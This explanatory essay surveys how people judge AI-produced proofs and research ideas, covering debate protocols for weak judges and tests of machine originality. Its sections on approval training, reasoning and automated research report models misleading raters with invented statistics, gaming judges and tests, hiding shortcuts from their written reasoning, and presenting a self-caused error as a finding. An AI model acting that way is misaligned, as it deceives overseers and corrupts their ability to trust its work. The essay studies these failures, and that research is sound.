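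The result is encouraging, but it comes from only four players. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary positions, so some of the gain may have come from warming up or getting used to AlphaZero's style. It also tested only whether the players could use what they had learned, which is just part of grasping an idea. A grandmaster may recognise a type of position and play it well without being able to say why the move works.

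The evidence from Go covers far more players but is less direct. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. The quality of human moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016. Professionals also played more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better play.

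Because a program did the scoring in this study, a professional who had memorised the openings it rated highest would have scored better without understanding them any better. The study is good evidence that people adopted what the machines found, but weaker evidence that they understood it. A fairer test of understanding would use positions that neither the players nor their programs had analysed, and the players would have to explain their choices.

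### Whether an unexplained answer is a solution

Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about what people gain from an answer without an explanation. In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) argue that such an answer is not a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a series of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that people can understand, pass on and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding its main ideas. They accept that Lean code provides certainty, but they compare OpenAI's "yes" to the Navier–Stokes question with the answer "42" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which is no use to the people who asked.

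De Toffoli and Duede draw on the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that the measure of success in his field is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". Critics had complained in 1993 of the opposite problem in one of Thurston's own great theorems, which came with major insights but incomplete proofs. They said this could block a field instead of inspiring it. De Toffoli and Duede therefore require both kinds of proof.

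After the Riemann announcement, De Toffoli and Duede added in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because a reader can, in principle, go through one herself instead of taking somebody's word for it. This objection to the Riemann proof is weaker than it may seem, because she can run the checkers on her own computer and so has to trust the programs and the hardware, but not Alpöge or Claude. However, she can't learn from the checkers why the theorem is true.

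Others are content to know the truth first and understand it later. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge as soon as they had verified the proof. The Jacobian counterexample supports this order. Anyone trying to prove the conjecture in three dimensions could stop on the Sunday, two days before Tao's explanation. Having a correct formula to take apart also made the explanation much easier to find, since nobody had found one in the previous 87 years.

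But people do not always go on to understand what the machine found. Engineers could already simulate fluids well, so the answer to the Navier–Stokes question makes little difference to them. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the methods they expected to develop while solving it, and some may lose interest now that they know the answer. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving people academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much like the credit they used to get for solving an open problem. This would give people more reason to work on explanations, but somebody would still have to judge which ones are good.

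Tao suggests that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified it. "Incomplete" is a better word than "wrong" because the theorem may still be true. A journal that turns down an unexplained proof has not falsely rejected the theorem, as long as nobody takes the decision as a sign that the theorem is false.

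In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that AI systems will invent kinds of mathematics that they can communicate to each other but not explain to people, and that trying to understand them might only slow progress. Shalyt and colleagues offer this as a provocation and mostly argue the opposite. They point out that Ptolemy and other early writers on optics predicted fairly well how light bends, even though they were wrong about how vision works. Good predictions can therefore come from a false theory, and a system that only predicts gives scientists no stated principles to question or refute.

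Jeannot (2026, *The Industrialization of Research*) writes that scientists use theories they understand to find errors, to extend an idea to a new subject by analogy, and to know when a theory will break down. He worries that they might end up needing AI to explain theories as well as to produce them. That would not be so bad if people could then use the explanations on their own, as readers of Tao's post can with the Jacobian counterexample.

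People lose less by going ahead without an explanation when they have other ways to check the idea. Number theorists can check proofs with Lean, but no such checker exists for a theory of how a new drug affects the heart. A doctor who understands the theory may see that it does not apply to a patient with kidney disease, but one who knows only that its predictions have usually been right may not discover this until after treating the patient.

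## How well people judge work above their own level

A weak judge is a person or model that has to assess the work of a more capable system. An example is a doctor who must decide about a treatment that only a machine understands. The usual argument that weak judges can cope is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Computer scientists can say fairly exactly when this is true, but much of the work that people want from machines falls outside those cases.

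### When checking is easier

In a Sudoku puzzle, the solver fills in a grid of 81 squares so that every row, column and marked box of nine squares contains each digit from 1 to 9. A hard puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a few minutes by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit and that the original digits are still in place.

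NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check in a number of steps limited by some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. No certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". If the question is whether a Sudoku grid can be completed, the certificate is the finished grid. (Strictly, the definition covers grids of every size, not just the usual one.) *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a more general case. To show that a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, a machine only has to supply values that satisfy them.

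The definition does not guarantee a short proof for a "no" answer. If a machine reports that a very large grid cannot be completed, the shortest proof it can give may be a record of every dead end.

A long plan usually has no short certificate either. Suppose a machine gives a city a forty-step plan for replacing its water pipes, and each step independently has a 98 per cent chance of working. The whole plan then has only a 45 per cent chance of working, although an engineer who inspects any one step will probably find nothing wrong. A policy argument is even harder to judge, because people may also disagree about what the policy should achieve.

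Sometimes the fault lies in how the work was done and can't be seen in the finished product. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system doing social science, which might calculate hundreds of statistics about different groups and then choose the most surprising one to analyse. A reader of the resulting paper could not tell how many others the system had tried.

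*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that even in mathematics, checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing it. If a system wrote 100 papers a day and 99 per cent were correct, readers would receive about one wrong paper a day without knowing which. The essay favours ten papers a year with formal proofs, which a program can check.

### The novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past results.

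A non-expert comparing two experts cannot assess most of their arguments directly. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. This problem is worse with language models, which can produce a fluent answer to any objection.

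Credentials record what other experts thought, so people who rely on them still have to decide whether to trust those experts. Bias is often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. But if everyone in a field shares a bias, comparing them will not reveal it.

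Counting experts is less reliable than it looks. Write H for the disputed claim, and A and B for the events that two experts endorse it. Their joint endorsement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A and H) / P(B | A and not H)].

Suppose each expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. The first expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. A second endorsement multiplies them by four again if the second expert reached her view independently. But if she only repeats the first expert's view, she will endorse the claim whether or not it is true, so her endorsement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman compares this to a guru with devoted followers.

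In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is right when the second fraction is 1, but a novice seldom knows whether it is. A follower who chose her guru carefully may also provide some evidence about the guru.

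AI systems often make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among the members of AI panels. For panels of copies of one Qwen3 model, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark (1 would mean that they always erred together). Mixing models from different developers did not make their errors independent. Someone who gets the same verdict from five chatbots may therefore have little more evidence than after asking one.

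Goldman thinks that past results may be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone in 2001 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can recognise her expertise without learning any astronomy. But novices often have no record to consult. A juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right, and a machine that proposes something entirely new may have no comparable record.

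### Training on approval

All of these signs are reliable only if nobody has optimised the expert to look trustworthy. Developers do something close to this when they train language models on human approval. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the score in reinforcement learning.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this improves the answers or only the ratings. They used two small models of the time. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer. They also hired ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.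 Everyone was paid more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the question-answering model once on ratings from that task and once on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
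|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, ratings from the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly improved. The trained model invented more convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, so the students depended more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but would have failed the student's first test.

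When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem was what the training rewarded. The time limits also matter, since a reader with an hour might have checked the invented statistics.

AI judges have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics questions in a format that gave it little room to reason. The model then judged its own answers and trained on the ones it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were right stayed at about 20 per cent. Judges from other model families also accepted more of its wrong answers after the training. When Zhou required judges from three families to agree, they still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers.

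Zhou found a remedy. A judge that had instructions to rework each problem still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers, but when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2 per cent. The reason is simple. If the judge solves a proportion s of these problems and accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

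false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − s.

In the experiment, s was about 0.93. For a judge who could solve only a tenth of the problems, the limit would be 90 per cent, and she would also reject nine out of ten right answers. The remedy therefore works for a judge who could have done the work herself but was taking the answer on trust, but does little for one judging work above her level.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed giving the judge a second machine, as capable as the first, whose job is to find fault with it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this could work for a change to a large piece of software that is too complicated for a person to review:

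1. One system writes the change and defends it.
2. Its opponent claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The defender traces the function through step by step to show that the value is right.
4. The opponent disputes a single step, which relies on a library of code written elsewhere.
5. The defender cites the library's documentation.
6. The opponent replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use.

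The judge then looks up which version is in use and awards the debate accordingly, without having to read the rest. If the defender's original claim is false, at least one of the claims it offers in support must also be false, and an opponent who keeps choosing a false one will eventually reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle.

Suppose a machine claims that White can force checkmate within ten moves of a chess position. Checking this directly could mean following about 30^20 lines of play. Instead, one player defends the claim by choosing White's moves, an opponent chooses Black's, and the judge looks at the final position. If the claim is true, a perfect defender always delivers mate, and if it is false, a perfect opponent always escapes. The judge follows only one line and needs to know only the rules.

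Irving and his colleagues proved the general result that, with two perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE. This is the class of questions that a program can answer, however long it takes, using an amount of memory limited by some fixed power of the question's length. It contains everything in NP, and computer scientists believe it contains much more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript. The number of bits the judge inspects grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so each doubling of the length adds at most a fixed number of bits.

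The theorem shows what a judge could do with perfect debaters, which can answer anything. Real debaters sometimes get stuck, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* objects that no AI system, however superhuman, is likely to solve the worst cases of the problems the theorem covers.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a way that debate can fail. Suppose a defender claims that a number thousands of digits long is prime, and divides this into a million smaller claims, each that there is no factor in a certain range. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. The opponent may therefore know that one of the million claims is false without knowing which, and the defender may not know either, so the debate cannot proceed. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally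 in experiments with debate.

One answer, from 2024, is to make the defender write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version where the defender makes one claim for each step of a calculation. The opponent interrupts at a claim it disputes, and the judge rules only on that claim. This prevents the defender from hiding a flaw in a claim that nobody has worked through, but it helps only when the full argument is short enough to write. That rules out the long number, because the defender would have to test every possible factor.

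Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different answer in 2025. The opponent gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. The defender then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, the opponent could give each of the million claims a probability of 99.9999 per cent. The defender loses because it does not know where the factor is and so cannot show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable.

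The cost is that a defender would also lose with this argument if the number really were prime. The method accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities, and here a change of one in a million to each claim makes all the difference. A true claim can still win if the defender finds some other, stable argument for it. (The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability in the wrong way. Three of the authors found and corrected it.)

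Li and colleagues simplified the method in October 2026 and gave it a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question and not just on average. In their version, the opponent may challenge one of the smaller claims or object that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Suppose a defender argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers support it. If the defender claims that 66 papers support it but the true number is 49 or fewer, at least 17 of those claims are false. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If the defender claims that only 50 papers support it, a single false claim could overturn the majority, so the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors and win.

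The debate may then continue about the chosen paper. After three such rounds, the opponent has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim, and repeating the debate 293 times raises the chance of catching a false argument to 99 per cent. The full argument could contain 99³, or 970,299, claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues also proved that no other method can do substantially better if it uses the human judge only to answer questions.

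Many sound arguments are as sensitive as the one with 50 papers. A proof that needs every step fails if any step fails, and so does the city's forty-step plan. This kind of debate suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. It also assumes that the judge answers the last small question correctly.

### Debates with real judges

Early experiments with debate were encouraging mainly when the judge lacked information. In several, debaters could read a story that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate could then do better than advice from a single adviser, but that its advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

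Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, and gave nobody a hidden text. Each person chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each took three turns of up to 100 words.

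Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Talking with a single adviser that argued for the wrong statement half the time made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). When the researchers combined the judges' answers by vote, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not improve accuracy further.

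The improvement is real, but random guessing would have been right half the time. A judge who is right 58 per cent of the time is unreliable for a method that needs correct answers to its small questions, although repeated and independent judgements would help. Among weaker AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

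Elasky and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model of each pair as judge. Debate helped in three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. The explanation, that an objection helps most when it gives the judge something she can verify, fits what Goldman says about novices, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

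Debate may also protect against the problem that Wen and colleagues found. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the best accuracy was 74.7 per cent. The best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in earlier runs it had also learned to exploit the judge, winning nearly every debate by writing at length.

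The judge in that experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so the result is good evidence about judges somewhat below the level of the work but weaker evidence about judges far below it. For the weakest judges, debate may not be the best format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked through their disagreements together. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average but made those of two stronger judges slightly worse.

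### Reading the model's reasoning

Experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning often persuades people instead of helping them find mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw a model's reasoning or an explanation accepted more of its answers, even though they earned a bonus for each correct judgement. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and that those who agreed were worse at noticing errors in the reasoning.

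Seeing an AI's reasoning can also help people, so how often they accept its answers doesn't show whether their judgment improved. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI assistant. They were least likely to ignore a correct verdict when they also saw the assistant's reasoning. But when the assistant was wrong, they relied on it too much if it gave evidence and reasoning with its verdict. People are also poor at judging which presentation helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants most often reported errors in correct reasoning when they used the formats they rated best for finding errors.

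Written reasoning may also leave out what the model did. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, the penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, so a judge who read only the reasoning would have thought that the training was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

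A model's written reasoning is better evidence that its work has a fault than that it has none. If the model writes that it will make up a figure, the judge has good reason to reject that figure, but she still has to check the figure when the reasoning contains no such statement.

### Which ideas a weak judge can assess

Judges make mistakes even when they know the subject. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) describes a collection of more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, 43 per cent of which human graders marked correct. In a test of judging accuracy, people scored 90.4 per cent and the best AI judge scored 85.4 per cent. If people were equally accurate on right and wrong proofs, about one in eight proofs they accepted would be wrong.

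A judge can also check every step of a solution and miss that it skips the analysis the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions to science problems that do this and still reach the right answer. For example, a model may find a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, without making any mistakes. The AI judges in the study missed such shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability.

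A weak judge is most reliable when an idea comes with a short proof that she can check, because her level then hardly matters. A child can check a completed Sudoku grid that she couldn't have solved herself. A weak judge can also do well with frequent predictions whose results she can see. The same is true of a conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence, provided that she can judge each piece and a capable critic helps her choose which to examine. She is least reliable when people can try an idea only once and it depends on every step being right, especially if its author has learned to win her approval.

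The same proposal can often be put in a form that is easier to judge. The city can ask for a version of the forty-step pipe plan that replaces the pipes in one district first and forecasts how much water that district will lose each month. It can then compare the forecast with the meter readings before deciding on the rest of the plan.

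## How the originality of machine ideas is tested

The city could tell from its meter readings whether the pipe plan worked, but not whether anyone had thought of it before. Researchers who study creativity usually count an idea as creative if it is both new and valuable, which rules out a random string of words and a familiar bread recipe. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden pointed out that "new" can mean new to the person who has the idea or new in history. If a child works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the idea is new only to the child.

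In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Boden described three kinds of creativity. Combining means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they compared the atom to the solar system. Exploring means finding something new within an accepted set of rules, as AlphaGo did with its shoulder hit. Transforming means changing the rules so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. For example, chemists assumed that carbon atoms join in open chains until August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that those in benzene form a ring.

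The kind of originality a test can detect matters because people who argue that networks only interpolate mainly deny that networks can transform. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics in a similar way, into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They list AI examples of the first two but put a question mark where an AI framework would go. Finding a solution is usually exploring and inventing a framework is transforming, but the division is rough. The idea of black holes, for example, came from a solution to equations Einstein had already written.

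### Experts rate the ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the first large comparison of experts' research ideas with a language model's. Forty-nine researchers in the field each wrote one proposal for a new way of prompting, or wording the instructions a model receives. They chose among seven topics, such as reducing factual errors, and spent five and a half hours on average.

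A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied a proposal on the same topic as each human one. It looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates. It then compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds and kept the winners. One researcher also chose a separate set of 49 machine ideas by hand, and only 17 of them matched the system's choices. To hide who had written what, the team had a model rewrite every proposal in the same style. In a small trial, experts then guessed the source correctly only half the time.

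Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. For novelty, they gave the human ideas an average of 4.84, the system's choices 5.64 and the hand-picked machine ideas 5.81. The machine ideas' lead over the human ideas held up under three statistical tests. The machine ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 for the system's choices against 6.61 for the human ideas), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

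The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submitted ideas in about the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also hardly agreed with each other. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers into two groups and checked whether one group's best and worst quarter of ideas matched the other group's judgement. They matched 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 71.9 per cent on the same measure for finished papers at a leading AI conference.

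Language models did no better as judges. The best one agreed with the reviewers 53.3 per cent of the time, and another did so 43.3 per cent of the time. The best model had correctly picked the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions 71.4 per cent of the time, so its success with papers did not carry over to ideas alone. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with expert reviews, reviews by language models concentrate on technical soundness and neglect novelty.

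A test like this can detect combining and exploring, but it leaves almost no room for transforming, because every proposal had to follow the same template and describe a project that someone could finish in about three months.

### Carrying the ideas out

The reviewers in 2024 had to guess whether each idea would work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine ideas by assigning them at random to 43 researchers, who did not know where the ideas came from. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, then scored the papers and the code.

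| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. Counting each review separately makes them look more convincing, though the difference in novelty is still not significant. Reviews of the same project are not independent, so it is safer to treat the final differences as possibly due to chance.

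Part of the fall came from changes the researchers had to make. One AI proposal had excited reviewers because it promised to have native speakers of several languages rate the results. The person who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money. A reviewer then complained that nobody could tell whether the method worked. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation this way, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. More of the fall probably came from reviewers seeing weak results, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. Before the experiments, they had often written that an idea would be exciting if it worked.

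The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change how original an idea is. The second group of reviewers may have noticed similarities to earlier work that were hard to see in a proposal, or may have given disappointing projects lower scores on everything. Either way, at least one group's novelty scores reflected something besides novelty.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the best models, so these scores are little guide to what machines can currently do. The result is more useful as a warning about panels, because in most cases an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterwards. For the AI ideas, the correlation between excitement scores before and after the experiments was moderately negative.

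### Borrowed ideas

An idea can look new because the reviewers have not read the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research was copied and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals made with the 2024 system, the four examples that Si and colleagues had published from it, and ten papers by another system, the AI Scientist.

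The experts judged that 18 of the 50 documents either matched an earlier method step for step or took a large part of their method from two or three earlier papers. The researchers behind the earlier work confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24 per cent of the total. Two of the four published examples were among the 12. The experts called only two documents completely original. The 2024 system checked for copying by searching a database of papers and having a model compare the closest matches, but this removed only about 1 per cent of proposals.

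All 50 documents came from machines, so we can't tell from the study how much borrowing the same experts would have found in human proposals. A method assembled from two or three papers is close to what Boden calls combining. It may be creative if the parts do something together that they didn't do separately, though the author should still name the sources. Searching for sources also has the kind of asymmetry Popper described, because one earlier paper proves that an idea is old, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is new.

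The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met those standards on any task. In the research tasks, the models still reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model judge how original its own ideas are.

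A model can also mistake its own error for a discovery. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finding might well have thought it new and interesting.

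### Theories from 25 models and 73 people

Scoring predictions against data makes the test depend less on taste. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) scored predictions by 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models. A statistical program had searched a large collection of academic papers for the features that best predicted whether a paper discussed racial inequality and, separately, gender inequality. Participants predicted which features the program would find and whether each made such discussion more or less likely, and they offered a theory of why. They also predicted which of 78 possible pairs of features would matter in combination.

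If p is a participant's list of predicted effects and q is the list the program found, the score is

p · q / (|p| |q|),

which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for complete opposition. The researchers also pooled the predictions within each group.

| Task | People, average | Models, average | People, pooled | Models, pooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
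| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

People and models were both close to chance on pairs of features for gender. The typical model was at least as good as the typical person, and much better on one task. But people gained more from pooling their predictions, and their pooled predictions were significantly better than the models' on single features for race.

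Pooling helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose the right answer is 10. Two people guess 6 and 14, and two models both guess 8. Each model is closer than each person, but the people's average is exactly right and the models' is still 8. In general,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses.

This is 16 − 16 = 0 for the people and 4 − 0 = 4 for the models. Li and colleagues scored accuracy differently but found the same pattern, with human predictions on average 86 per cent more diverse.

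The models' theories were also more elaborate, with about seven causal links and five hidden factors, compared with five links and two hidden factors in the human theories. Two senior academics who did not know the source rated a sample of the theories, and a language model rated all of them. The academics and the language model both preferred the models' theories. Theories with more links received higher ratings but did not predict the data any better, so a panel that ranked the theories by quality would have favored detail that did not improve accuracy.

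After seeing the real results, the models changed their theories more than people did. People changed theirs most when their predictions had been badly wrong, but how much a model changed its theory was not clearly related to its earlier errors.

This test can detect exploring, and combining to some extent, because participants could connect the listed features in unexpected ways. Only 18 of the 98 participants chose the share of female authors as a predictor of writing about race, although it was among the strongest. The test could not detect transforming, because the accuracy score would have given no credit to a participant who rejected the listed features and proposed a better way to describe the papers.

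### Sameness

Li and colleagues measured how similar the explanations were by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then grouped explanations whose numbers were close together. The 25 models had apparently produced much the same theory. Depending on the task, 92 to 100 per cent of their explanations fell into a single dense group, compared with 10 to 32 per cent of the human ones.

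A single model also repeats itself. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt included the titles of the model's earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of one AI agent on the same task often got stuck at very different scores, each trying variations on its own narrow set of ideas. He then split the agent into several copies at regular intervals. Each copy kept the files but lost the conversation so far, and work continued from whichever copy scored best. Over 13 tasks, this improved the average score by 44 per cent compared with taking the best of several ordinary runs that used the same amount of computing. The agent was therefore held back partly by its record of its earlier work, and not by an inability to think of other ideas.

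Using more agents does not solve the problem either. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing each other's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Maier thinks the results support, with qualifications, the common view that agents are good at finding mistakes and poor at finding new insights.

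Sameness and lack of originality are different faults. If 25 models all proposed the same theory and no person had ever thought of it, the theory would still be new. Tests of diversity measure how many different ideas a group of models produces, which matters most when the first idea is wrong.

### Training on the past

Suppose a model trained only on text written before 1905 came up with special relativity, which Einstein published that year. The idea would be new to the model, but physicists could recognise it at once because they have had more than a century to understand it. A test with a historical cut-off could therefore detect transforming, unlike the expert panels.

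The simplest way to try this is to tell a modern model to forget everything after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model its memory ends on such a date. But a model trained on Einstein's work still has what it learned from that work. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompts of this kind did not produce convincing period writing. In up to a fifth of cases, the text contained disclaimers about not being familiar with something "as of 1914". Further training on old texts helped, but readers could still tell the results from real period writing.

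The only sure method is to train a model on old text from the start. The same researchers did this with books from 1880 to 1914, and estimate that it would have cost $1,440 at commercial prices. Their model, GPT-1914, is about as capable as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. If it failed to discover relativity, the failure would show very little, since GPT-2 could not do original physics either, even though it was trained on modern text. There is also far less old text than modern text to train on.

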